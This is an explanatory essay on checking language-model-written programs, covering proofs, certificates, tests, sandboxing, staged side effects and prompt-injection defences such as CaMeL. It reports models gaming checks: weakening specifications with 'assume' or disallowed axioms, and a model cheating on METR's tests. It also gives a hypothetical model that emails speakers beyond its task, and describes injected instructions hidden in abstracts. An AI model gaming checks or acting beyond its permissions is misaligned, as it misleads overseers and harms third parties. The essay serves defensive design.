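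τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, allows a comparison. LACUNA solved 76.0% of its 392 tasks. The paper describes this as on par with the benchmark's standard agent, which calls tools one at a time and doesn't write code. But the results table gives that agent 90.0% with the same model, and on the retail tasks the gap was 80.9% to 58.8%. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the scores were closer, at 33.2% for the standard agent and 29.1% for LACUNA.

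The lower scores may come from the type check, from having to write programs at all, or from having to write them in Scala, which is much rarer than Python in models' training data. On the retail tasks, the compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's code and 3.2% of Gemini's. On the telecom tasks, it rejected 89% of Gemini's code, and most turns made no progress. Code that fails the check never runs, but it also doesn't complete the task.

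### What a type leaves unchecked

If the organiser asks for a value of type `Map[Talk, (Room, Slot)]`, the compiler ensures that the plan assigns rooms and slots to talks, and a map can't give one talk two places. The compiler would still accept an empty map, or the plan in which talks 12 and 40 clash. In the bank example, code that subtracts 5 instead of 50 has the right type. LACUNA's retries don't help with such mistakes, because the model gets another attempt only after the compiler rejects code.

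A type can include more of the specification. *Refinement types* attach a condition to a type, such as "a whole number between 1 and 8", or relate the output to the input. Zhao and colleagues name them as a natural next step for LACUNA. With them, the organiser could ask for a plan in which no speaker has two talks in one slot. But Rice's theorem covers the question of whether a function always returns such a plan, so the compiler will often need help to verify that it does.

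### A proof that comes with the program

George Necula introduced *proof-carrying code* in 1997 so that a computer could safely run code from a stranger. The computer's owner publishes a policy, for example that the code must stay within its own part of memory. The supplier sends the code with a formal proof that it follows the policy. Before running it, the owner's computer works out from the code itself what the proof must establish, then checks that each step of the proof is valid. If someone alters the code on the way, the proof either fails or still establishes that the altered code follows the policy.

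The owner doesn't have to trust the supplier or know how the supplier found the proof. A small program can check a proof mechanically, even though finding one can take great ingenuity. Hutter's algorithm is too slow to be practical because it has to find the proof itself. A language model can take the supplier's role, and the outer program can take the owner's.

Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, shows what the model has to write. Suppose the organiser has a list of expected audience sizes and needs the largest, to see whether the biggest room will do:

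```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures  m in a
  ensures  forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |a|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |a|
    invariant m in a
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line gives the precondition that the list isn't empty. The `ensures` lines give the postconditions that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger. Dafny turns the method into logical formulas and passes them to a solver. The solver can't check the loop separately for every possible list length, so it needs the `invariant` lines, which are statements that should hold before and after each pass. It checks that they are true before the first pass and that every pass keeps them true. When the loop ends, k equals the length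 of the list, so the last invariant applies to the whole list and matches the last postcondition.

The model writes the invariants as its part of the proof. A false invariant only makes the check fail, so the outer program can accept invariants from an untrusted model. The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the specification, so the outer program has to supply those itself.

Unlike Necula's design, Dafny and Verus rely on a large solver, and nobody can check its result without running the same software. The proof assistant Lean is closer to Necula's design because a small core program, the *kernel*, checks every step of a complete proof. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates a Rust program and its specification into Lean, where the claim that the program meets the specification becomes a theorem. The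 model may write only the proof. The system rejects the proof if a single character of the theorem has changed or if the proof uses an axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.

The kernel can't check whether the Lean version means the same as the original Rust. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and the outputs always matched those of the Rust programs. They had to rewrite the code or specifications of 27 problems before the translation would work.

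### How often models succeed

*Vericoding* is a recent term for writing code with machine-checked proofs. Success depends heavily on the language and on how much of the work the model has to do. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) found that, in one set of tasks, 87.3% were solved by at least one of the tested models in Dafny, but only 46.8% in Verus.

Scores on DafnyBench have risen quickly. The benchmark removes the invariants and similar hints from 782 finished programs, and the model has to restore enough of them for Dafny to verify each program. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best score rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% in the 2025 benchmark. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reached 92.7% using Gemini 3.1 Pro and a loop that returns Dafny's error messages to the model.

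Scores have changed more on Verina, a set of 189 tasks in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that nine models in the 2025 benchmark together solved 25.4% of the tasks. In *P³* (2026), an agent with Claude Opus 4.7 planned each program together with its proof and solved 74.6%. A plain agent with the same model and ordinary Lean tools solved 68.8%, so most of the rise probably comes from better models and access to those tools.

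VeriContest separates the stages of the work. It has 1,006 competition problems in Rust, each with a specification that experts have reviewed. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, the best of ten models, a single attempt at each task:

| Given | To write | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Code | 97.51% |
| Description | Specification | 57.16% |
| Specification and code | Proof for Verus | 13.82% |
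| Description | All three | 6.76% |

Proofs were by far the hardest stage, but newer models given feedback have largely overcome that difficulty. Serbanuta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the Lean versions of all the problems in a slightly earlier edition, and it proved all 1,325 theorems, with a median time of 3.4 minutes and a median cost of $1.20. The first official check accepted 71% of the proofs, though the model could try out drafts in Lean beforehand. Serbanuta and colleagues reported this result themselves, and they work for Asymptotic, which develops the verifier.

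Opus 5.5 also attempted the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It succeeded on 18 at the first attempt and on 49 within ten. The known proofs had been public since May 2026, so the model may have seen some of them. That explains the Lean proofs less well, since nobody had published any.

Verifying larger pieces of existing mathematics and software has also become feasible. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 318 lemmas of reglang, a library for the proof assistant Coq, while earlier systems had proved barely one in eight. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step procedure, with human review, that produced verified versions of more than thirty published algorithms, including the Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test, an intricate method for analysing networks.

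Writing both the program and its proof remains harder than writing the proof alone. Breen and colleagues translated 250 competition problems into Dafny with their specifications. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of them in a single attempt. Their repair loop solved 56.4% within 20 attempts, but only 28.0% of the hardest group.

Many of those verified programs were also too slow to use. Breen and colleagues translated the 127 that solved easy and medium problems into Python and ran the competition's own tests. Only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. Dafny's translation into Python is partly responsible, but the specifications also put no limit on running time, so a model can use a slow method that is easier to prove correct. A scheduling function that tries all 40! arrangements could be proved correct, so the outer program would still need its time limit.

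### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A verifier checks a program only against its specification, so it can't catch a requirement that the organiser wanted but left out. If the specification for `Largest` omits `m in a`, a method that returns the largest number plus a billion can pass. If the only postcondition is that the result isn't negative, a method that always returns 0 can pass. With no postconditions, Dafny checks little more than that the method finishes without an error.

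A verifier can accept a program without proving that its results are correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes Dafny code that a tool then converts to Python. They tested it with Claude Opus 4.7 on the HumanEval programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so the verifier had no general statement about their results to prove. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. Vempaty and colleagues point out that a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference, so 1.9% is not the share of useful proofs.

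Their own system requires the reference. Even so, 11.48% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.82% failed on another. Most of these failures probably come from specifications that don't capture the problem, although a fault in the tests or the translation could also cause a failure.

The timetable has a trap of this kind. A careful organiser might write:

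```
method Schedule(talks: seq<Talk>) returns (r: Option<Plan>)
  ensures r.Some? ==> Complete(r.value, talks) && NoClash(r.value, talks)
```

The specification requires that any plan the method returns places every talk and has no clashes. It also allows the method to return `None` if it finds no plan, so a method that always returns `None` satisfies it. To rule this out, the organiser has to add that `None` is allowed only when no valid plan exists. That is much harder to prove, because the proof must show that the search always finds a valid plan if one exists. The original condition is easy to guarantee, because the method can run the checker on its own plan and return `None` if the plan fails. But then the proof gives the organiser little more than the outer program's check of the result.

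A model can also weaken the specification itself if it has the chance. Breen and colleagues check that every original condition is still in the file. They reject commands such as `assume`, which makes Dafny accept a fact without proof, and have another model look for subtler tricks, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true. Kani allows assumptions too, and Delmas and colleagues warn that a false one makes any proof succeed, because it leaves no inputs to check. An agent's score can depend on which shortcuts are allowed. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), an agent with Claude Opus 5 solved 100 tasks under the benchmark's rules, but 89 once proofs that used disallowed axioms were excluded.

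Human-written specifications are also unreliable. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 problems with human-written specifications. They judged 80 of the specifications to be wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. The original study had solved one problem from start to finish. Sosso and colleagues' agents solved up to 59 by CLEVER's own standard, and up to 96.2% of the problems whose given parts were sound, so much of what had looked like a limit on the models was due to faulty problems.

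### Testing the specification

Xie and colleagues require a specification to accept every correct program and reject every incorrect one. The first requirement is fairly easy to test with a program that is known to work. To test the second, they built Post2Exe, which turns a postcondition into a small program and runs it on wrong answers to check that it rejects them all.

One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number isn't there. The original postcondition accepted −9 and −8 as an answer. By testing postconditions against wrong answers, Post2Exe exposed 60 incomplete ones in a benchmark that experts had already reviewed. It can convert 85% of the postconditions, and it finds a gap only if the postcondition accepts one of the wrong answers tried. The organiser could do the same test by hand, using one timetable that omits a talk,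 one that uses a ninth room, and one that moves a speaker's talk to after their flight.

Another test compares a new specification with a trusted one. CLEVER requires a proof that the two are equivalent, which is strict but depends entirely on the trusted version. Sosso and colleagues found 13 problems whose descriptions allowed a reasonable reading other than the official one, and a model that chose that reading got no credit. The test can also pass two useless specifications, because any two specifications that no program can satisfy are equivalent.

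When nobody has written a specification, a model can try to derive one from existing code, but it may copy the code's mistakes. Ding and colleagues give an example from a C compiler that Claude had written. One function recognises the language's reserved words, but it wrongly rejects some, including `nullptr`, after checking only the first letter. A specification derived from the function itself included this error as intended behaviour. Ding and colleagues instead derived the specification from the code that calls the function. That code relies on the function to recognise every reserved word, so the new specification exposed the bug. Their system found 522 new bugs in large programs. A model reasons in plain language and the system then runs tests to confirm each bug, so it doesn't give the guarantee of a formal proof.

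*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a function's callers, but uses a solver to test what the model infers. If the solver finds an input that breaks the function, the system checks whether any caller could supply it. If none could, the model adds the missing condition to the specification, and the solver checks the function again. The results hold only within the chosen bounds and for callers that meet the inferred conditions.

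Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, separates *conformance*, whether a program satisfies a formal statement, from *fidelity*, whether that statement means what the request meant. Software can often decide conformance, but no procedure can decide fidelity, because the request is in ordinary language. A single example can still show that a statement lacks fidelity. Shashank's system has two models formalise the same request without seeing each other's work or the program. It then searches for a case that one version accepts and the other rejects, and shows that case to the person who made the request.

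In one test, a shop wanted free shipping on orders from $50 and a total charge that never fell when a customer added an item. A $49.99 cart costs $54.98 with shipping, while a $50.00 cart costs $50.00, so the rules conflict. Three models detected the conflict, but each resolved it differently and wrote at least 134 tests that its own code passed. The system found the conflict before any code existed and asked which rule should take priority.

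Shashank used ten such tasks, each with a planted conflict. The models' code broke the request in 33 places, and all 33 passed the models' own tests. The system wrongly approved three of them, all from one task with an ambiguous phrase. Both formal versions and all three programs were based on the same interpretation of that phrase.

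## Checking the result and limiting what the run can do

A proof about the scheduling function covers every list of talks it could be given. The organiser needs only one timetable for one list, and the checker can determine whether that timetable is valid, regardless of how the function behaves on other lists. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this check, because the theorem concerns the behaviour of programs and a finished timetable is data.

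Checking an answer can also take much less computation than finding it. Collberg and Proebsting (2000), in *AlgoVista*, give the example of factorising a large number. Finding a factor is generally thought to be hard, but a single division shows whether a proposed factor is right.

### Checking a matrix product without multiplying

The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices needs n³ multiplications, which is a billion when n is 1,000. Suppose an inner program has returned a matrix C and the outer program wants to know whether C really is the product of A and B. Doing the multiplication again would cost another billion. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a cheaper test:

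1. Choose a random column x of n numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Compute Bx, then A(Bx), and separately Cx.
3. If A(Bx) and Cx differ, reject C. If they agree, accept C or repeat the test with a new x.

Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes n² multiplications, and the test does this three times. For n = 1,000, a trial takes about 3 million multiplications.

A correct C always passes, since A(Bx) = (AB)x. To see how often a wrong C passes, let X = AB − C, so that the test rejects C exactly when Xx is not zero. If C is wrong, some row z of X has a nonzero entry, say the one in position k. The matching entry of Xx is

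$$z_k x_k + \sum_{j \ne k} z_j x_j.$$

Once every number in x except x_k is chosen, the sum on the right is fixed. The two possible values of x_k then give different totals, and at most one of them can be zero. So a wrong C passes a trial with probability at most 1/2.

A small case shows both outcomes:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 10 \\ 10 & 21 \end{pmatrix}$$

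The last entry of C should be 20. With x = (1, 0), A(Bx) and Cx are both (4, 10), so the test misses the error. With x = (0, 1), A(Bx) is (10, 20) and Cx is (10, 21), so the test rejects C.

A wrong C passes all 20 independent trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. The 20 trials take 60 million multiplications, 6% of the work of recomputing the product. The argument depends on C being fixed before x is chosen, so the outer program must generate the random numbers itself after it receives C.

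### Checkers that call the program again

Freivalds' test never uses the program that produced C. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a general theory in which the checker may also run that program on other inputs. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, summarise the definition. Let P be a program that is supposed to compute a function f, and let x be the input of interest. A checker must behave as follows:

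- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts with high probability.
- If P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects with high probability.
- If P(x) is right but P is wrong on some other input, the checker may do either.

One of Blum and Kannan's problems is to decide whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. The organiser might face this problem when hoping to reuse last year's timetable. She draws each year's talks as points and joins two points if their talks share a speaker. If the two drawings can be made to match by renumbering the points, last year's slots and rooms will work. Suppose an inner program P compares the drawings and returns "different". To check this answer, the outer program tosses a coin to pick one of the drawings, renumbers its points at random, and has P compare the result with this year's drawing.

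If the drawings are different and P is correct, P will return "same" for every copy of this year's drawing and "different" for every copy of last year's. If the drawings are the same, a renumbered copy contains no information about which one it came from, so P can match the coin only half the time. The chance that it matches 20 tosses in a row is again 1/2²⁰. The outer program can therefore check a negative answer using only P's behaviour.

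This check requires 20 more runs of P. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) notes that such checkers may take longer than the original work. Collberg and Proebsting describe a stricter expectation, that a checker should be faster than the program for large inputs and use a very different algorithm, so that the two are unlikely to share a mistake.

### Answers that come with evidence

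A *certifying algorithm* returns its answer along with evidence for it, called a *certificate* or *witness*. A separate checker takes the input, the answer and the certificate, and accepts the answer only if the certificate proves it correct.

Suppose the conference had only two time slots but plenty of rooms, and the organiser asked whether a timetable without speaker clashes exists. The organiser would have no grounds to trust or dispute a plain "no". McConnell and colleagues' first example is the same problem, stated as colouring a network's points with two colours so that joined points differ. An algorithm can put one talk in slot 1, every talk that shares a speaker with it in slot 2, the talks that share a speaker with those in slot 1, and so on. If this produces no clashes, the timetable is the certificate. If two talks that share a speaker end up in the same slot, tracing back how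 each got there gives a loop with an odd number of talks.

Such a loop proves that the answer is "no". Say Ana and Ben give talk 1, Ben and Carla give talk 2, and Carla and Ana give talk 3. The two slots would have to alternate around the loop, but with an odd number of talks, the last would land in the same slot as the first and clash with it. To check the certificate, the outer program only has to confirm that the number of talks is odd and that each talk shares a speaker with the next, including the last with the first. The organiser doesn't need to know the theorem that an odd loop exists whenever two slots are too few.

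LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, adopted this approach after a programming mistake in version 2.0. The mistake was in a function that checked whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines. The published algorithm was correct, but the function wrongly rejected some networks that can be drawn this way. The next version returned evidence with every answer, though at first it was much slower on large networks than the version without evidence.

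The checker can have a bug too. LEDA's developers used to argue that checkers are simple enough to assume correct. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes an attempt to prove one of LEDA's checkers correct that found a bug in it. The checker was meant to confirm a *matching*, a set of a network's lines with no shared endpoints, but it never tested whether the proposed lines belonged to the network. The organiser's checker would make the same mistake if it looked for clashes but didn't confirm that every room in the plan exists.

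### Results that are hard to judge

A good certificate is not always available. If a salesman has to visit 50 towns, it is easy to check that a proposed tour includes them all, but checking that no shorter tour exists seems to take as much computation as finding the shortest tour. Similarly, the organiser can confirm that a plan has no clashes, but not that it has the least possible walking between rooms. The outer program can test whether a plan is valid and beats the one made by hand, so it could accept any plan that passes both tests.

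A report that no timetable exists is also hard to check once there are five slots. A speaker with six talks would prove it, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every impossible list. The outer program can accept the easy proofs and treat every other "impossible" as "not found".

McConnell and colleagues also prove that any deterministic program can return some kind of certificate without becoming much slower. However, the construction needs a formal proof that the program is correct, so all the difficulties of proof remain. They suggest a more practical mix of proof and certificates for finding the lowest-weight set of links whose removal splits a network in two, a problem with no known certificate. In one method, each step solves a smaller problem that does have a certificate, and the short loop around the steps is easy to verify and needs verifying only once. An outer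 program can use the same division if a person writes the loop and inner programs supply the certified steps.

Many software tasks have no quick calculation that shows the result is right. If the inner program is a repair to someone's code, for example, the outer program usually runs tests instead.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

Each test specifies what should happen for one input, so a set of tests is an incomplete specification. Souza, Lou and colleagues (2026) give an example in *FlyCatcher* from ZooKeeper, a system for coordinating groups of computers. One ZooKeeper function should list the items stored under a heading. They changed it to always return an empty list, and ZooKeeper's large test suite still passed because its test of that function only uses headings with nothing under them.

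EvalPlus drew attention to this weakness in 2023, when language models were much less capable. It gave the HumanEval problems about 80 times as many tests, and many model-written programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

Harder benchmarks have the same problem. The SWE-ABS project added tests to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that several systems in earlier sections tried to fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 repairs that had passed before, or about 20%. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), all 30 leading submissions changed rank as a result.

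*TestJack* (2026) audited individual runs that had passed their benchmark's tests. On SWE-bench Verified, 61 of 805 passing runs, or 7.6%, failed the audit. The share was 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, although the SWE-Marathon figure is based on only 28 runs. SWE-Marathon's creators wrote its tests from scratch.

Retrying makes gaps in the tests more costly. Suppose a model writes a correct program 20% of the time, and the tests pass a wrong program 10% of the time. With one attempt, the outer program accepts a wrong program with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. If it allows up to five independent attempts and stops at the first that passes, the probability rises to

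$$0.08 \times \frac{1 - 0.72^5}{0.28} \approx 23\%,$$

where 0.28 is the chance that an attempt passes and 0.72 the chance that it fails. Retrying also raises the chance of accepting a correct program, from 20% to 58%, so it may still be worthwhile. But 29% of the accepted programs are wrong in this example. If the model were right 80% of the time, the same tests would leave only 2.4% wrong. Passing a given set of tests is therefore weaker evidence on a hard task than on an easy one.

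Repetition helped in Freivalds' test because each trial used new random numbers. Running a fixed set of tests 20 times leaves the same gaps.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also check for things the task never mentioned. SWE-bench takes its tests from the change that originally fixed the bug, so they may require that change's exact error message or order of results. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified to avoid such problems. Three annotators rated each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that had no major faults.

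In 2026 OpenAI re-examined 138 of those 500 tasks, choosing ones that its model o3 did not consistently solve. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. Because of how OpenAI chose the tasks, the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but about 82 of the 500 would be faulty even if the other 362 were perfect. OpenAI's automated review judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks in another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, to be broken, and human annotators judged 34.1% broken.

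So a high score on these benchmarks may partly reflect the model's lucky guesses about unstated details, or its memory of the original fix. Comparisons between two harnesses that use the same model on the same tasks are less affected, though a difference of one or two percentage points means little.

Benchmark makers have begun to repair their benchmarks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) used models to compare each task's instructions with its tests, then ran four agents on every task and had a model decide whether the agent or the task caused each failure. The audits flagged 200 tasks, and the new edition keeps 642 of the original 731. The audit in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) is stricter. When a model suspects that a test is unfair, the audit accepts the suspicion only if someone can produce an alternative fix that the test actually rejects. Models still judge whether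 the alternative is reasonable.

Making tests stronger can make them unfair. Before reporting its results, SWE-ABS inspected the tests it had added and found 53 tasks out of 500 in which new tests depended on details of the reference solution. It had to revise or remove those tests.

An unfair test wastes the organiser's attempts. If the checker requires the plan to be in order of room number but the prefix doesn't include that rule, valid plans will fail until the five attempts run out. When the checker rejects a plan, the organiser should examine both the plan and the rule it broke.

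The outer program could have a model write the tests, but the tests may be wrong. *DeCon* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that 62.4% of the test assertions that four early models wrote for HumanEval were incorrect. Most of these failed on a correct program, and the rest didn't run. Current models should do much better, but the paper's remedy is still useful. Yu and colleagues had a model write general postconditions, threw out any that contradicted a few worked examples from a person, and used the rest to filter the tests. With GPT-4's postconditions, the surviving correct tests kept 99.3% of their ability to find faults. Without the human examples, they kept only 74.3%.

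### Keeping the checker out of reach

In the cases so far, the inner program failed the tests, or wrongly passed them, by accident. A model may also write a program to pass the tests rather than do the task. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, encountered this in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated, and METR did not regard the figures as robust.

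If cheating can affect a benchmark's result this much, an outer program can't treat passing tests as proof that the task is done. It must prevent the inner program from accessing the checker and any random numbers the checker uses, just as it protects the list of talks by passing only a copy.

How much the outer program should reveal after a failure depends on whether the checker's tests cover every case. The 780 pair tests cover every possible speaker clash, so telling the model that talks 12 and 40 clash can only help it. When the tests are only a sample, detailed feedback on all of them can lead the model to write a repair that fits only the sample, so the outer program should hold some tests back for the final decision. It should also test the checker itself. Collberg and Proebsting ran a public collection of checkers that strangers could add to. They required each new checker to accept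 its own examples and reject most of the other checkers' examples, because a checker that accepted everything would have been worthless.

### Effects that happen before the check

Since rejecting a result can't undo what the program has already done, a check at the end is not always enough.

One response is to check continuously while the program runs. Souza and colleagues have a model turn existing tests into *runtime checkers* that keep their own record of what should be true. In the ZooKeeper example, the checker records every item added or removed and compares the count with the function's return value. They obtained 334 checkers from 400 tests and judged 300 correct by running them against other tests. The largest slowdown from the checkers was 2.7% in the best case and 40.3% in the worst.

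Catching an error immediately can be much harder than catching it eventually. McConnell and colleagues discuss monitors for priority queues, which store items and return the smallest on request. A monitor that may report an error later adds only a small fixed amount of work per operation, on average, while one that must report it immediately has to do roughly as much work as the queue itself. Late detection is good enough if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

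For that reason, the outer program should restrict what the inner program can do during the run. LACUNA, the Scala system from the previous section, does this with permissions in the types. Most systems instead run the inner program in an isolated process or virtual machine that has copies of the files it needs and no network connection.

Each resource needs its own limit. Collberg and Proebsting ran strangers' checkers with the restricted privileges of code on a web page and stopped any that took too long. But as far as they knew, Java at the time offered no way to cap memory, so a program could still use up the machine's memory within its time limit. If the inner program can call a model, spending needs a cap too, and the outer program should apply it before each call because it can't take back a payment. If a call costs at most 2 cents and the budget is $5, the outer program can calculate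 that 780 calls could cost $15.60 and refuse to start them.

Some tasks need outside effects, and then the outer program can *stage* them. The inner program prepares the action in a form that is easy to discard, and the outer program carries it out after the check:

| Action | During the run | After acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Change a file | Write to a temporary copy | Replace the original |
| Update a database | Make the changes in an open transaction | Commit the transaction |
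| Book a room | Place a hold that expires | Confirm the booking |
| Send an email | Return the text as data | Send it |

Discarding a staged action is better than undoing a completed one because it leaves no trace. For example, the organiser can cancel a confirmed room but may lose the deposit. Staging also makes it simpler to rerun a program after a failure, because actions that were only staged have no side effects to repeat.

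Shashank classifies an agent's rules as enforced, delegated or broken. A rule is *enforced* if the software around the model guarantees it for every output the model could give. It is *delegated* if it holds only as long as the model's output respects it, and *broken* if it can fail even when the output respects it. For example, the rule that no email goes out before the organiser approves the timetable is delegated if it relies on a comment in the prefix asking the model not to send email. It is enforced if the inner program is isolated and has no access to the mail server.

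### Fixing the program before it reads untrusted data

Even a program that sends email only with permission may send the wrong thing if someone else influences how the model writes the program. The conference abstracts come from dozens of people the organiser has never met. If a model reads the abstracts while deciding what to do next, it may follow an instruction hidden in one of them. This is called *prompt injection*.

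CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, settles the steps before any such text appears:

1. One model receives the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a program that carries out the whole request.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. When the program has to extract something from untrusted text, it passes the text to another model, which can't use any tools and can only return a value.
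3. The interpreter records where every value came from. Before each tool call, it checks a policy written in advance, such as one that allows details of a speaker's health to go only to the organiser.

For the organiser, the program might loop over the 780 pairs of abstracts, ask the model that has no tools whether each pair covers similar subjects, and build a timetable from the answers. An abstract could still mislead that model into a wrong "yes" or "no", but it couldn't add a step to the program, because the program was complete before the model read any abstracts.

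In its designers' 2025 tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the hidden-instruction benchmark, while the same kind of agent without the defence completed 84%. In the LACUNA study's newer comparison, at most one attack succeeded against CaMeL with either model, which supports the security claim.

This protection conflicts with the freedom of self-programmed execution. A typical SPELL program adds what it reads to its own source, so whoever wrote a file it reads can influence the next program. CaMeL is better suited to tasks whose steps are clear from the request, like the timetable, than to open-ended ones, like the search for a bug. An outer program for an open-ended task can't set all the steps in advance, but before the inner program reads anything, it can still set which effects are possible and which need approval.

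### A valid timetable and forty emails

Suppose the organiser writes in the prefix that speakers need to know their slots by Friday, and the outer program runs the completion with the organiser's permissions. The model writes a good scheduling function and adds a few lines that email each speaker a time and room. The checker confirms that the plan the function returns includes all 40 talks, tests the 780 pairs and finds no faults, so the outer program accepts the plan.

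By then the emails are in 40 inboxes. The organiser opens the plan and sees that the keynote speaker, who uses a wheelchair, has a room upstairs. Swapping two rooms fixes the timetable in a minute, but two speakers now have emails giving the wrong room. It would have been worse if the first completion, the one with the clash, had also contained the lines that send the emails, because every speaker would have received a faulty timetable and then a different one after the retry.

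A stricter checker wouldn't have helped, since the plan it examined was valid and contained no mention of email. The organiser has to change how the program runs:

```
plan   = run_isolated(completion, copy_of(talks),
                      network = none, seconds = 60, memory = "1 GB")
faults = check(plan, talks)
if there are faults:
    build the next prefix and try again

drafts = [write_email(talk, plan[talk]) for talk in talks]
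if organiser_approves(plan, drafts):
    send(drafts)
```

A person wrote `write_email` and `send`, and both stay in the outer program. If the model again adds lines that send email, those lines fail because the model's code has no network connection. The outer program can treat the error as a fault and have the model rewrite the function without those lines. When a plan passes the checker, the organiser sees it next to 40 unsent drafts. The organiser moves the keynote downstairs, runs the checker again on the edited plan, and has the outer program rewrite the drafts before sending anything.

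## Inner programs that write further programs

In the timetable example, the scheduling function returns a plan and stops. If the outer program lets the function call the model, the function can also request programs, such as one that groups similar talks and another that repairs clashes, and those programs can request more. The outer program then depends on code that it did not request and may not receive.

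O'Connor tested whether models can set up such chains. In a game of telephone, a loop passes a sentence from one self-call to the next, and each call rephrases it. GPT-5.4 wrote a working version in 4 of 8 trials. It succeeded in all 8 trials of an auction in which three self-calls submit sealed bids and the highest bid wins. When the calls had to run in the background, through a more complicated interface, GPT-5.4 completed 9 of 24 games and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol completed 22. On ordinary benchmark tasks, O'Connor found only two attempts to delegate work to other agents, and both probably did harm.

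### Fifty hand-overs

Suppose that each time one program hands the task to the next, the task has a 98% chance of staying intact, whatever happened before. A hand-over fails if, for instance, the new program leaves out the rule about speakers. The chance that the task survives 50 hand-overs is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36,$$

and for 200 hand-overs it is below 2%.

Real errors are probably not independent, since one model writes all the programs and may misread the same phrase each time. A later program might also fix an earlier error by luck. But once a rule is missing from the text that the programs pass along, later programs have nothing to restore it from.

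A check at the top changes the outcome without improving any of the hand-overs. If the checker catches every damaged result and the outer program starts the chain again after each rejection, it never returns a damaged timetable. With five attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 90%. The price is extra work, and the outer program can reduce it by checking along the way and restarting from the last good point. With unlimited retries, the average number of hand-overs is:

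| When the outer program checks | Chain of 50 | Chain of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 137 | about 11,400 |
| After every 10 hand-overs | 61 | 245 |
| After every hand-over | 51 | 204 |

Checking work along the way requires a rule for judging it before it is finished. The organiser can check a half-filled timetable for clashes, but in a search for a software bug, there may be nothing to test until someone proposes a repair.

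A result that passes an imperfect checker is more likely to be damaged after a long chain of hand-overs than after a short one, just as it is more likely to be wrong on a hard task. If the checker misses 10% of damaged results, about 0.2% of the results it accepts are damaged after one hand-over, and about 15% after 50.

A final check still can't undo what the programs have spent or sent, and a long chain gives them more chances to do harm. If each of 50 programs has a 1% chance of emailing the speakers too early, there is about a 39% chance that at least one will. The outer program has to prevent such effects at every level.

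### Approving a successor in advance

A program can check the final result only if it is still running at the end. A program that permanently hands over control, as the Gödel machine may, has to approve its successor beforehand, and that successor may later approve another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent *tiles* if its rule for approving successors also approves successors that use the same rule.

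The agent usually can't work out everything its successor will do. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discussed this in a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's summary, *New report* (2015), an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *Vingean principle*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and they call reliable reasoning about one's own future versions *Vingean reflection*.

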